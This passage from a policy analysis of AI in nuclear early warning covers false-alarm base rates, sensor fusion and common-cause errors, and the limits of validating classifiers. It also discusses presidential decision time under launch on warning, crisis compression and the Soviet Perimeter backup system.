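All of these alarms were false, so the record can show only how well people rejected false ones. An officer who dismissed every warning from 1960 to 1995 without looking at it would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater pointed to the "air of confusion" that remained on 3 June after the command posts had decided that the missiles were not real, and asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown feared that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

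## How likely an attack is when the alarm sounds

No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm so far has been false. That history should affect how far anyone believes the next alarm, however good the sensors are. The base rate is how often real attacks occur, before anyone takes a warning into account. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the base rate with the accuracy of the system. For alarms it comes down to dividing the true alarms by all the alarms:

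*chance that an alarm is real = (attacks per year × share detected) ÷ (attacks per year × share detected + false alarms per year)*

The figures here are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that real attacks occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, that the system detects 99 per cent of them, and that it gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years there would be ten attacks, nearly all of them detected, and 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would signal a real attack. If engineers cut false alarms to one a century, that share would rise to about 9 per cent. If false alarms stayed at one every ten years but a crisis raised the attack rate to 0.1 a year, it would be about 50 per cent.

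A 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still serious. At the peacetime rate, the chance that an attack begins in any given half-hour is about one in 18 million, and the alarm raises it to one in a hundred. That could justify starting bomber engines, since crews can switch them off again, but it is a very poor basis for launching missiles that nobody can recall.

The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If the rate is 0.0001 attacks a year, the first answer falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and at 0.01 a year it rises to 9 per cent. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, apply Bayes' rule to the American warning system and warn that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for them. They ask how much weight a prudent decision-maker should give to that uncertainty when an error could lead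 to an accidental nuclear attack. Bayes' rule shows that a highly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, but it cannot give a president a trustworthy percentage to act on.

### Moving the threshold

Alarms become more believable if the system requires stronger evidence before raising one. The table below extends the peacetime example. It assumes that the system scores 1,000 harmless events a year, and that the scores of harmless events and real attacks form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

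| Threshold for an alarm | False alarms | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 a year | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| As in the example above | 1 in 10 years | 1% | 1% |
| Higher | 1 in 100 years | 4% | 9% |
| Very high | 1 in 1,000 years | 10% | 47% |

At the highest threshold, an alarm is almost as likely to be real as false, but the system misses one attack in ten. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) treats this trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as unavoidable, which is true for a given system with given data. But a better sensor or classifier can reduce both errors at once, which is the main argument for using machine learning in early warning.

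A state can use a different threshold for each stage of its response, as the American conferences did, but it must also leave time to respond. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) argue that an intelligence analyst deciding when to warn must weigh false alerts against missed ones and allow for the lead time that response plans require. Engineers have met the same problem in fusion research. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) describes a neural network that predicts when plasma in an experimental reactor is about to become unstable. Lowering the probability needed to trigger an alarm gave operators more warning but also more false alarms. A missile-warning system that must report sooner will likewise have less of the track to judge.

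### What a second sensor is worth

A second sensor that fails for different reasons can reduce false alarms far more than a higher threshold can. Suppose that the infrared satellites and the radars each give one ten-minute false alarm every ten years, and that a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. The two overlap only if the radar alarm begins less than ten minutes before or after the infrared alarm. The chance of a radar false alarm starting in that twenty-minute window is about one in 263,000. Since infrared false alarms come once every ten years, the two would overlap about once in 2.6 million years.

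If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, an alarm on both would be real more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even at the peacetime base rate. But requiring both sensors to detect the missiles would raise the share of attacks missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

If 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the other sensor, a joint false alarm would happen about once in 200 years, some 13,000 times as often as before. The chance that a joint alarm is real would fall to about 16 per cent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Such faults would cause almost all joint false alarms, so making chance coincidences even rarer would help little.

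Marsh's estimate of the risk of accidental launch depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent. From NORAD's records, Marsh took an average of one serious false alarm a year and calculated how often a second would follow by chance within 27 minutes, in time for the president to launch in response to both. This would happen at most once in 19,467 years, and Marsh concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident if it required warnings from both infrared and radar sensors. But if one in twenty of those yearly alarms had affected both kinds of sensor, a false alarm on both would have occurred about once every twenty years. The faults of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers that handled data from every sensor, and using both infrared and radar does not protect against such faults.

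Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, examined the same weakness in 1987. According to Hayes's summary in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2018), Carter thought it very unlikely that several sensors would report the same false attack unless they shared a way of failing. He thought it more likely that people would draw the wrong conclusion from a confusing mixture of true and false data. Conflicting reports were "not an aberration, but the norm", because the sensors were too imprecise to agree routinely. Carter also warned that adding too many sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, by introducing more conflicting reports, complexity and new shared faults.

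A single fusion model can introduce a common cause of error even when the sensors have none. The model is a trained program that combines infrared and radar tracks into one score. If its developers mislabelled a type of harmless launch, or an update introduces a bug, the model can misread both tracks at once. It may also have learned to treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the satellites have reported a launch nearby. The radar then appears to confirm the infrared warning, when the model has counted the infrared warning twice. Separate models for each sensor would reduce this danger, but would not remove it if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

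People can weaken the two-sensor rule without any software. According to Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so one false sensor report could be enough. Bayes' rule does require giving an alarm more credence in a crisis, but a crisis is weaker evidence than a second independent sensor. In the worked example, a crisis and one sensor give a 50 per cent chance of a real attack, while two independent sensors give 99.9 per cent even in peacetime. Blair also wrote that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to consider treating an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

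### Why a learned classifier is hard to validate

To justify replacing an existing program with a learned classifier, developers would have to measure how often the classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses attacks. They can measure false alarms using archives of ordinary sensor data, which contain thousands of possible missile events a month, but they need long records to show that false alarms are rare. If a classifier raises no false alarms in 30 years of data, its developers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it raises fewer than about one every ten years. To show a rate below one a century, they would need 300 years of data with no false alarms.

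The rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure. To show with the same confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, developers would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss, and there has never been a real mass attack to train or test it on. Test launches can show that the sensors detect individual missiles, but not how the classifier would handle hundreds at once, perhaps after some sensors had stopped working. Even data from real wars can mislead. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to later conflicts.

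Developers can fill the gap with simulations, but simulated attacks reflect the developers' assumptions. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Programmers who shared that view would simulate large attacks, and a classifier trained on them could learn to classify small ones as false alarms. More runs of the same simulator would not reveal the mistake, because they would contain the same assumption.

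A classifier can become less accurate when weapons or sensors change, even if its code has no faults. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre in flight and do not follow the predictable arc of a ballistic missile, and the satellites due to replace SBIRS will produce different data from the old ones. Developers can replay old recordings through new software, but they cannot get thirty years of recordings from a new sensor. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that tests of nuclear-related AI cover this loss of accuracy over time, known as model drift, as well as false alarms and how well people and software perform together.

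Many classifiers attach a probability to each result, and the Pentagon's September 2026 call for space-threat software requires confidence scores. Such a score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events scored at 90 per cent are real about 90 per cent of the time. Checking calibration requires many events with known outcomes at each level of confidence. Weather forecasters can check rain forecasts every day, but nobody can check forecasts of nuclear attack this way.

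A classifier can also be poorly calibrated because of how its developers assembled the training data. Suppose they train it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, so that it has enough examples of each. In the worked example, the system raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and for one harmless event in 10,000. On the balanced training data, an alarm would therefore be right about 99.99 per cent of the time. In service, with 1,000 harmless events a year and one attack in a thousand years, the same alarm would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Developers can correct the score if they know the base rate, but for nuclear attack they would have to guess it. An officer who saw "99.99 per cent" on a screen would need to know what base rate it was calculated from.

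### Published estimates of inadvertent war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms would lead to an inadvertent nuclear war, in which a state launches what it wrongly believes is a counterattack. Their answers differ enormously. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's figures and assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning in a serious crisis. It concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Wallace told Banner (1986) in an interview that the danger came during a crisis, when "they take the locks off".

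Marsh also used NORAD's figures but reached the opposite conclusion for a country that waits for two kinds of sensor. Much of the difference comes from what each study treats as a false alarm. The number of Missile Display Conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and revised criteria for calling conferences. There were no higher-level Threat Assessment Conferences from 1981 to 1983. Marsh criticised an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for treating the lower-level conferences as false alarms and assuming that any that lasted too long would automatically lead to retaliation.

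Barrett and colleagues built a more elaborate model of the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause an accident, estimated a range for each event, and used a computer to pick values from those ranges 10,000 times. The mean chance of inadvertent war each year was 2 per cent and the median was 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

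The model assumes that American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still apply and that Russia's system works in much the same way. Its most likely rate for US-Russian crises is one every fifty years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. In the main version of the model, these rare, short crises account for about half the estimated risk.

The chance that a leader would launch is the hardest number to defend in Barrett and colleagues' model. They knew of one false alarm that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, and that president, Yeltsin, did not launch. From that single case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three for similar alarms in calm periods. For crises, for which they had no cases, they gave every probability from zero to one equal weight, which makes the average one in two. Both values reflect a lack of data, and they probably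 push the risk estimate upwards. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are likely to be too high, but add that the model may still understate the total risk because it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

The historical record is only a weak check on such estimates. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent war would be nearly even. Barrett and colleagues calculate that those years rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual probability above about 8 per cent. They note that their median is close to the engineer Martin Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 per cent a year, but Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends the general method as a way to estimate the risk of disasters that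 have not yet happened and to find paths to war that people might overlook. He accepts that it is much harder to apply to deterrence than to nuclear power stations.

These models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. The size of this reduction also depends on the model's assumptions, but its direction is easier to trust than the 0.9 per cent estimate. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence for the probability of nuclear war and that relative risks may help decision-makers more than absolute ones.

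### Would AI reduce false alarms?

Advocates of AI in early warning hope it will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises their argument that AI can process huge amounts of data quickly, and that greater accuracy would lower the risk of both accidental war and a successful surprise attack. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* points out that the data behind an alarm are usually vague, uncertain and incomplete, so no AI system can always be right. This limit applies equally to the software and crews that an AI system would replace.

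In the Federation of American Scientists report, Austin Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but calls the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated assessment. AI is good at combining different kinds of data quickly, especially where there is a long historical record. It could compare a new track with observations of earlier launches and add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrols.

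The argument is strongest for familiar events. The United States has watched missile and space launches for decades, and a classifier trained on them could plausibly recognise a routine launch better than a fixed rule does. If it reduced false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent in the worked example, but about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

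Fusion could cancel the gain for alarms that both sensors raise, which matter most. Suppose that AI cuts each sensor's false alarms from one in ten years to one in a hundred, but passing both sensors' data through one model raises the share of false alarms with a common cause from 5 to 50 per cent. Both sensors would still give a false alarm together once in 200 years. Crews would see far fewer false alarms overall and might trust each alarm more, although two-sensor alarms would be no more reliable than before. Other participants in the roundtable Long wrote for did worry that using AI to combine early-warning data could increase the risk of accidental error.

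Adding intelligence about readiness can also lead an adviser to count the same evidence twice. In the example, a crisis makes an attack about a hundred times as likely, and a model given information about the crisis would correctly raise its estimate from 1 to 50 per cent. If the adviser then treats the crisis as a further reason to believe the alarm, and gives it full weight again, the estimate would rise from 50 to 99 per cent. To avoid this, the adviser would have to know exactly what evidence the model's estimate already included.

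Long gives no false-alarm rate for either the present system or an AI replacement, so outsiders cannot compare them directly. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The Pentagon could compare the two systems by running both on the same recorded data, but it would have to count missed launches and errors common to several sensors as well as false alarms. Long's judgment is plausible for the routine sorting of tracks, but there is no public evidence that it holds for the rare joint alarm that would reach a president.

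## How automation changes the time for a decision

An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Faster software might give the president more of that half-hour to think, or it might lead everyone involved to expect an answer sooner. Which is more likely depends partly on how that time is used now.

### Three time budgets

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of American policy, published a minute-by-minute timetable for launch on warning in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He did not cite documents for the steps.

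In this timetable, satellites detect the plume one minute after a Russian launch. By the fourth minute, crews at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and dial advisers into a conference, which takes until about the ninth minute. STRATCOM's commander then spends a minute describing the threat and the options. The president can deliberate until the seventeenth minute.

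The first warheads could land ten minutes later, and sending and carrying out the order takes all of that time. The Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits a message about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews authenticate it, and their missiles leave the silos between minutes 22 and 27. These figures roughly fit a 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, described by the National Security Archive (2019), which found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Haste creates risks at this stage too. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

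The president therefore has at most seven minutes, and possibly far fewer. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Waiting for radar may explain part of the difference. Blair expected ground radars to detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so a president who insisted on confirmation from a second kind of sensor might have only two minutes left by then. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives less than 20 minutes, but that seems to cover all the time between detection and the deadline.

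The president may also get less advice in those minutes than the procedure provides for. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers would join the president's emergency conference. Blair wrote that senior advisers sometimes do not join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

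A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In *Night of Murder*, Lewis estimates that in the extreme case, a missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual, would arrive in about ten minutes. On Blair's timetable, it would land just as STRATCOM's commander finished the briefing. If getting the land-based missiles clear takes seven minutes, as RAND estimates, the president would have to order their launch by the third minute, before the crews had given their first assessment.

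There are reasons to doubt that an attack on American silos would look like this. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that existing submarine missiles could fly depressed trajectories to bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need manoeuvring warheads to hit hardened targets such as silos. The CIA (1982) expected Soviet submarines to use standard trajectories, which take longer. A close-in attack would mainly threaten bombers, command posts and the president. The problem may be harder for Russia. *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond*, a late-1990s briefing by the Los Alamos Study Group, argues that American submarine missiles could destroy Russian silos, and that Russia might have too little warning to launch the missiles inside them first.

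India and Pakistan may have no time for a decision at all. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a missile could arrive in as little as five minutes. Radars and satellites would give about the same amount of warning, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six, and thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed. According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile can reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles need ten to fifteen to reach India.

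In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a missile that crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reports that the missile flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace. It turned towards Pakistan only after flying 70 to 80 kilometres, so even a crew that had tracked it from launch would have had little time to work out where it was going. ThePrint notes that Europe also faced such short times during the Cold War, when NATO stationed Pershing missiles there.

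The table applies Blair's American timings to all three cases, although neither India nor Pakistan follows American procedures.

| Step | Russian missile to the United States | Submarine missile from close in | Missile between India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27–30 minutes | About 10 minutes | 5–7 minutes |
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| First assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
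| Conference and briefing | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | Missile lands after 1–3 minutes |
| Leader's decision | Up to 7 minutes | None | None |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 10 minutes | No time before impact | No time before impact |

### What faster software could save

If new software cut the first assessment from 180 seconds to 10, it would save 170 seconds, just over 9 per cent of a thirty-minute flight. The saving would matter much more to a president who received all of it, because Blair's seven minutes would become nearly ten, and Lewis's two or three would become about five or six.

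The actual time saved would probably be less. By Blair's figures, a Russian missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, so ten seconds after detection the satellites would have observed only the first part of the burn. Faster software cannot process data that the sensors have not yet collected. An early track is also consistent with many possible targets, as the early tracks of the Soviet launches of March 1980 were.

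Radar also limits how much time automation can save, because radars cannot confirm an attack until the missiles come within their view, however fast computers process the satellite data. If the president waits for both kinds of sensor, faster analysis of the satellites' infrared data does not add to the time left after the radars confirm the attack. It does let staff start finding the president and the advisers earlier, though it cannot ensure that the advisers answer their phones.

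*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) also found that in a large-scale attack even perfect detection would give the president "only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Congress requested the study, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues saw more promise in training the president's advisers, most of whom have little experience of nuclear procedures, and in displays that would help a president understand the situation sooner. Since faster warning gains so little time, they suggested that the United States could concentrate on making false alarms less likely.

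Saving the same 170 seconds would not make launch on warning possible for the shorter flights. In the submarine case, detection, a ten-second assessment, the conference and the briefing would still take more than seven of the ten minutes, and crews would need about five more minutes to launch the first missile. In the 300-second South Asian case, 230 seconds would remain after the assessment, which is less time than an American conference and briefing take.

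### Who gets the minutes

Supporters of AI in early warning generally assume that leaders would get the time it saves. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says that faster detection might let a president make a more prudent decision with more information. Chambers and colleagues likewise suggest using the time to consult advisers and compare courses of action. Nothing in the technology prevents this. The deadline for launching land-based missiles depends on when enemy warheads arrive, so a faster assessment does not oblige anyone to decide sooner.

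However, officials do not always describe the goal this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports that General Cotton wanted AI for "better, faster decisions", and that his successor, Correll, hopes to turn an advantage in data into "decision advantage", which usually means deciding better or sooner than an opponent. A command that prioritizes speed may use the minutes saved by automation to decide sooner rather than more carefully.

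Commanders could use up the time saved without anyone intending it. If the first assessment came three minutes earlier, the conference would open earlier, and participants might expect the president's answer earlier too. Military planners could also use up the time by extending launch on warning to attacks that were previously too fast for it. Higgins, who favours AI as an aid to warning, worries that states will rush to automate and quicken their responses, and argues that AI should support decisions without necessarily speeding them up.

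The history of launch on warning is a partial precedent. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command in the National Security Archive's documents suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might destroy American silos. With infrared satellites in service, launch on warning became part of the nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Planners used better warning partly to make a quick launch possible, although the satellites did not give them the idea. There is no comparable public record of what a nuclear command has done with time saved by AI, so the claim that the time will disappear is a prediction.

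An adversary could also cancel out the time that automation saves. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide vehicles could cut the time for a decision to single-digit minutes by avoiding sensors until late in their flight. They do not fly much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, and infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches them. The single-digit figure therefore makes most sense as a measure of radar warning. Crews would still know about the launch, but they would find it harder to confirm the track or predict the target. Processing the first infrared signal faster would not solve that problem.

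### The compression argument

The larger worry is competition between states. If one state uses AI to speed up its military decisions, its rival's slower forces begin to look vulnerable. In a crisis, the rival then feels pressure to launch before it loses those forces. To be able to launch early, it drops some of the checks that would have caught a false alarm.

The evidence that rivals are speeding up is good, but most of it concerns conventional war. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 presents AI adoption as a race. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, with AI helping both sides find and track targets. One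 military analysis described the pace as a "90-second war" that lasted for months.

AI Frontiers doubts that nuclear planners need this kind of speed, because they choose most of their targets in advance. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Even with so many requests, this is limited evidence, because a state is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

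It is also uncertain how vulnerable faster rivals would make nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that AI could help conventional weapons find and destroy mobile missiles, submarines and command posts, but it expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term. The danger is greater for smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, and SIPRI thinks fear of American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Most of these forces are vulnerable because an enemy can find their weapons, and faster decisions would help only by allowing the weapons to be launched before they were destroyed.

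The 1968 history shows that fear of losing vulnerable missiles can create pressure to launch early. South Asia shows signs of similar pressure. Lewis cites Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, who see India "flirting" with the idea of destroying Pakistan's nuclear forces first, though many Indian experts say the two scholars have misread the evidence. Chambers and colleagues think the United States would face high pressure only if an adversary launched a massive attack on its nuclear forces that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also argue that the ability to launch quickly helps deter such an attack, since Russia could not count on destroying the missiles before they left their silos. This argument depends on what Russian leaders would think, which nobody can test directly.

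The evidence is mixed on the last step, that states would drop checks. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction relaxed a check on theatre warnings in a crisis or war, but Strategic Air Command added a check after the false alarms of June 1980. Mian and colleagues concluded from missile flight times that India or Pakistan could respond to a warning before impact only if the response were predetermined and automatic.

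A state with too little time to decide can choose not to launch on warning. SIPRI notes that India and China typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which rules out a launch within minutes. This may no longer describe China well if the Pentagon is right about China's new silos and early-warning counterstrike capability. France has no launch-on-warning policy. Shorter decision time is therefore a danger mainly for states that already plan to launch quickly or are moving in that direction, and other nuclear states will not necessarily join them.

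### How conventional AI shortens a nuclear crisis

AI can reduce the time leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis even when it is not used in any nuclear system. SIPRI describes two ways this could happen. Decision-support systems could speed up the fighting, so that leaders have to respond before they understand what the other side is doing. AI could also make conventional weapons better at finding and hitting targets that matter to a nuclear force, which might lead a government to consider using its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

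Both dangers are greater because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites serve both, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire conventional or nuclear missiles. An army might attack a satellite or radar to win a conventional battle, and its opponent might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. A fast campaign could reach such targets within hours, before diplomats had explained what was and was not under attack.

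According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks to which it might respond with nuclear weapons, but Russia has not responded that way. The attacks show that conventional weapons using AI can reach parts of a nuclear force, and that a state can suffer such attacks without escalating to nuclear use.

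The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* suggests that leaders who think someone has manipulated their early-warning data may feel compelled to act quickly rather than risk paralysis. They could also wait for better information. SIPRI acknowledges that researchers have not studied the nuclear effects of conventional AI in much depth, and it does not measure how much time AI removes from a crisis. Its case rests on plausible mechanisms and a few examples.

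### What delay is worth

At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, one panelist argued that "decision latency", the time a state takes to respond, can help calm a crisis. Diplomacy and other human channels move slowly, which gives governments room for restraint. Participants saw uses for AI in monitoring and warning but worried that faster systems would leave less time for judgment, communication and correction.

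The Cuban missile crisis, the usual example of why decision time matters, lasted thirteen days. According to AI Frontiers, American officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later discarded them. Under time pressure, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In February 2019, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly considered firing missiles at Pakistan unless it returned a captured pilot. Accounts differ on whether he was bluffing, but Pakistan had time to release the pilot, which let both sides stop.

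In these cases, leaders had days. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* distinguishes the days leaders have to discover and manage a crisis from the minutes they have to respond to a launch. Even in 1962, American commanders would have had only minutes to respond to a launch from Cuba once the Soviet missiles there were operational. The essay argues that in South Asia the time to discover and manage a crisis has shrunk dramatically. In 2019, for example, people tracked and reported Indian aircraft movements in real time, which sped up Pakistan's response.

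Over the days of a crisis, delay allows leaders to negotiate and reconsider. After a missile warning, a few extra minutes are too short for diplomacy but can be enough to discover a false alarm, as they were in 1979 and 1980. If AI shortened a crisis by a day but saved 170 seconds in missile assessment, leaders would almost certainly be worse off. But delay can also be dangerous. Chambers and colleagues point out that an adversary that had already used nuclear weapons might be preparing more strikes, and that a president who waited for better information could lose the chance to prevent them.

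The evidence for the value of delay comes from a few crises, all of which ended without nuclear war. Leaders used the time well in those cases, but the cases cannot show how often a longer crisis would have given leaders more opportunities to make a mistake.

### Earlier warning and safer forces

Better data could give leaders far more time to decide if it warns them before a launch rather than after one. Chambers and colleagues recommend looking for signs that an adversary is preparing to strike, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. Such signs might give leaders hours rather than seconds. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll believes AI can spot signs of change long before a human analyst can, leaving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders.

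Chambers and colleagues accept that analysts might read too much into an adversary's behaviour, but they consider this risk manageable because an early warning of this kind would prompt planning rather than a launch. Their argument is persuasive as long as the adversary cannot see the planning. If a government responded by sending submarines to sea or preparing its bombers, the adversary's own AI might detect these moves just as early, and the adversary might take them as signs of an attack.

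Submarines that an enemy cannot find remove much of the need to hurry. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Only the missiles in silos face the earlier deadline. Chambers and colleagues say that successive American administrations have chosen not to rely on launch on warning, and that a president could ride out an attack and still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues nonetheless oppose giving up the option, mainly because they think it helps deterrence.

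Experts disagree about whether submarines will stay hidden. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, tells ChinaTalk that the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years, because AI is becoming so good at picking out faint signals. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to transparent and expects AI to also help submarines avoid detection, but says even a 10 per cent increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its forces. Both views are forecasts, and the data that would settle the question are among navies' most closely guarded.

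Retaliation from secure submarines also depends on someone being able to send them an order. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who expected to die, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel pressure to launch early even if the submarines were secure. A missile fired at Washington from close offshore would create that pressure. Extra minutes of warning would help in this case because the president could use them to get away.

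## Automatic retaliation and machine advice on response

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup command system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It would send a retaliatory order to surviving missiles even after the leadership was dead, which could ease the pressure on threatened leaders to launch early.

A normal Russian launch order goes through the Kazbek system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and that a launch needs a code from at least two of them. Perimeter is a backup in case an attack destroys Kazbek.

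### How Perimeter works

The best-known account comes from a journalist. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, relied largely on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel. Together with Ryabikhin's description of the missiles involved, it gives this sequence:

1. A high official switches Perimeter on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.
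3. If they register one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the General Staff.
4. If the link works, and between 15 minutes and an hour pass with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, because someone is presumably alive to give orders.
5. If the link is dead, the system passes launch authority to the crew on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.
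6. If the crew decides to retaliate, it launches special command missiles, which radio the launch order to surviving silos and submarines as they fly.

People therefore act at the beginning and at the end, while in between the machinery determines whether the country has suffered a nuclear attack and whether its leaders are out of contact.

Perimeter responds to explosions, so a false missile track like the one Petrov saw could not set it off. It could still give a false indication of attack, which RAND treats as one of three main paths to inadvertent nuclear war. A heavy conventional attack on Moscow could satisfy several of its checks at once by shaking the ground, raising the air pressure and cutting the link to the General Staff. Only the radiation sensors and the bunker crew would then be left to distinguish that attack from a nuclear one.

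Former Soviet officials disagreed about how automatic the system was. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises what they told researchers working for the Pentagon around the end of the Cold War. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored a trigger that would fire the command missiles as soon as sensors detected a nuclear strike, but had abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis.

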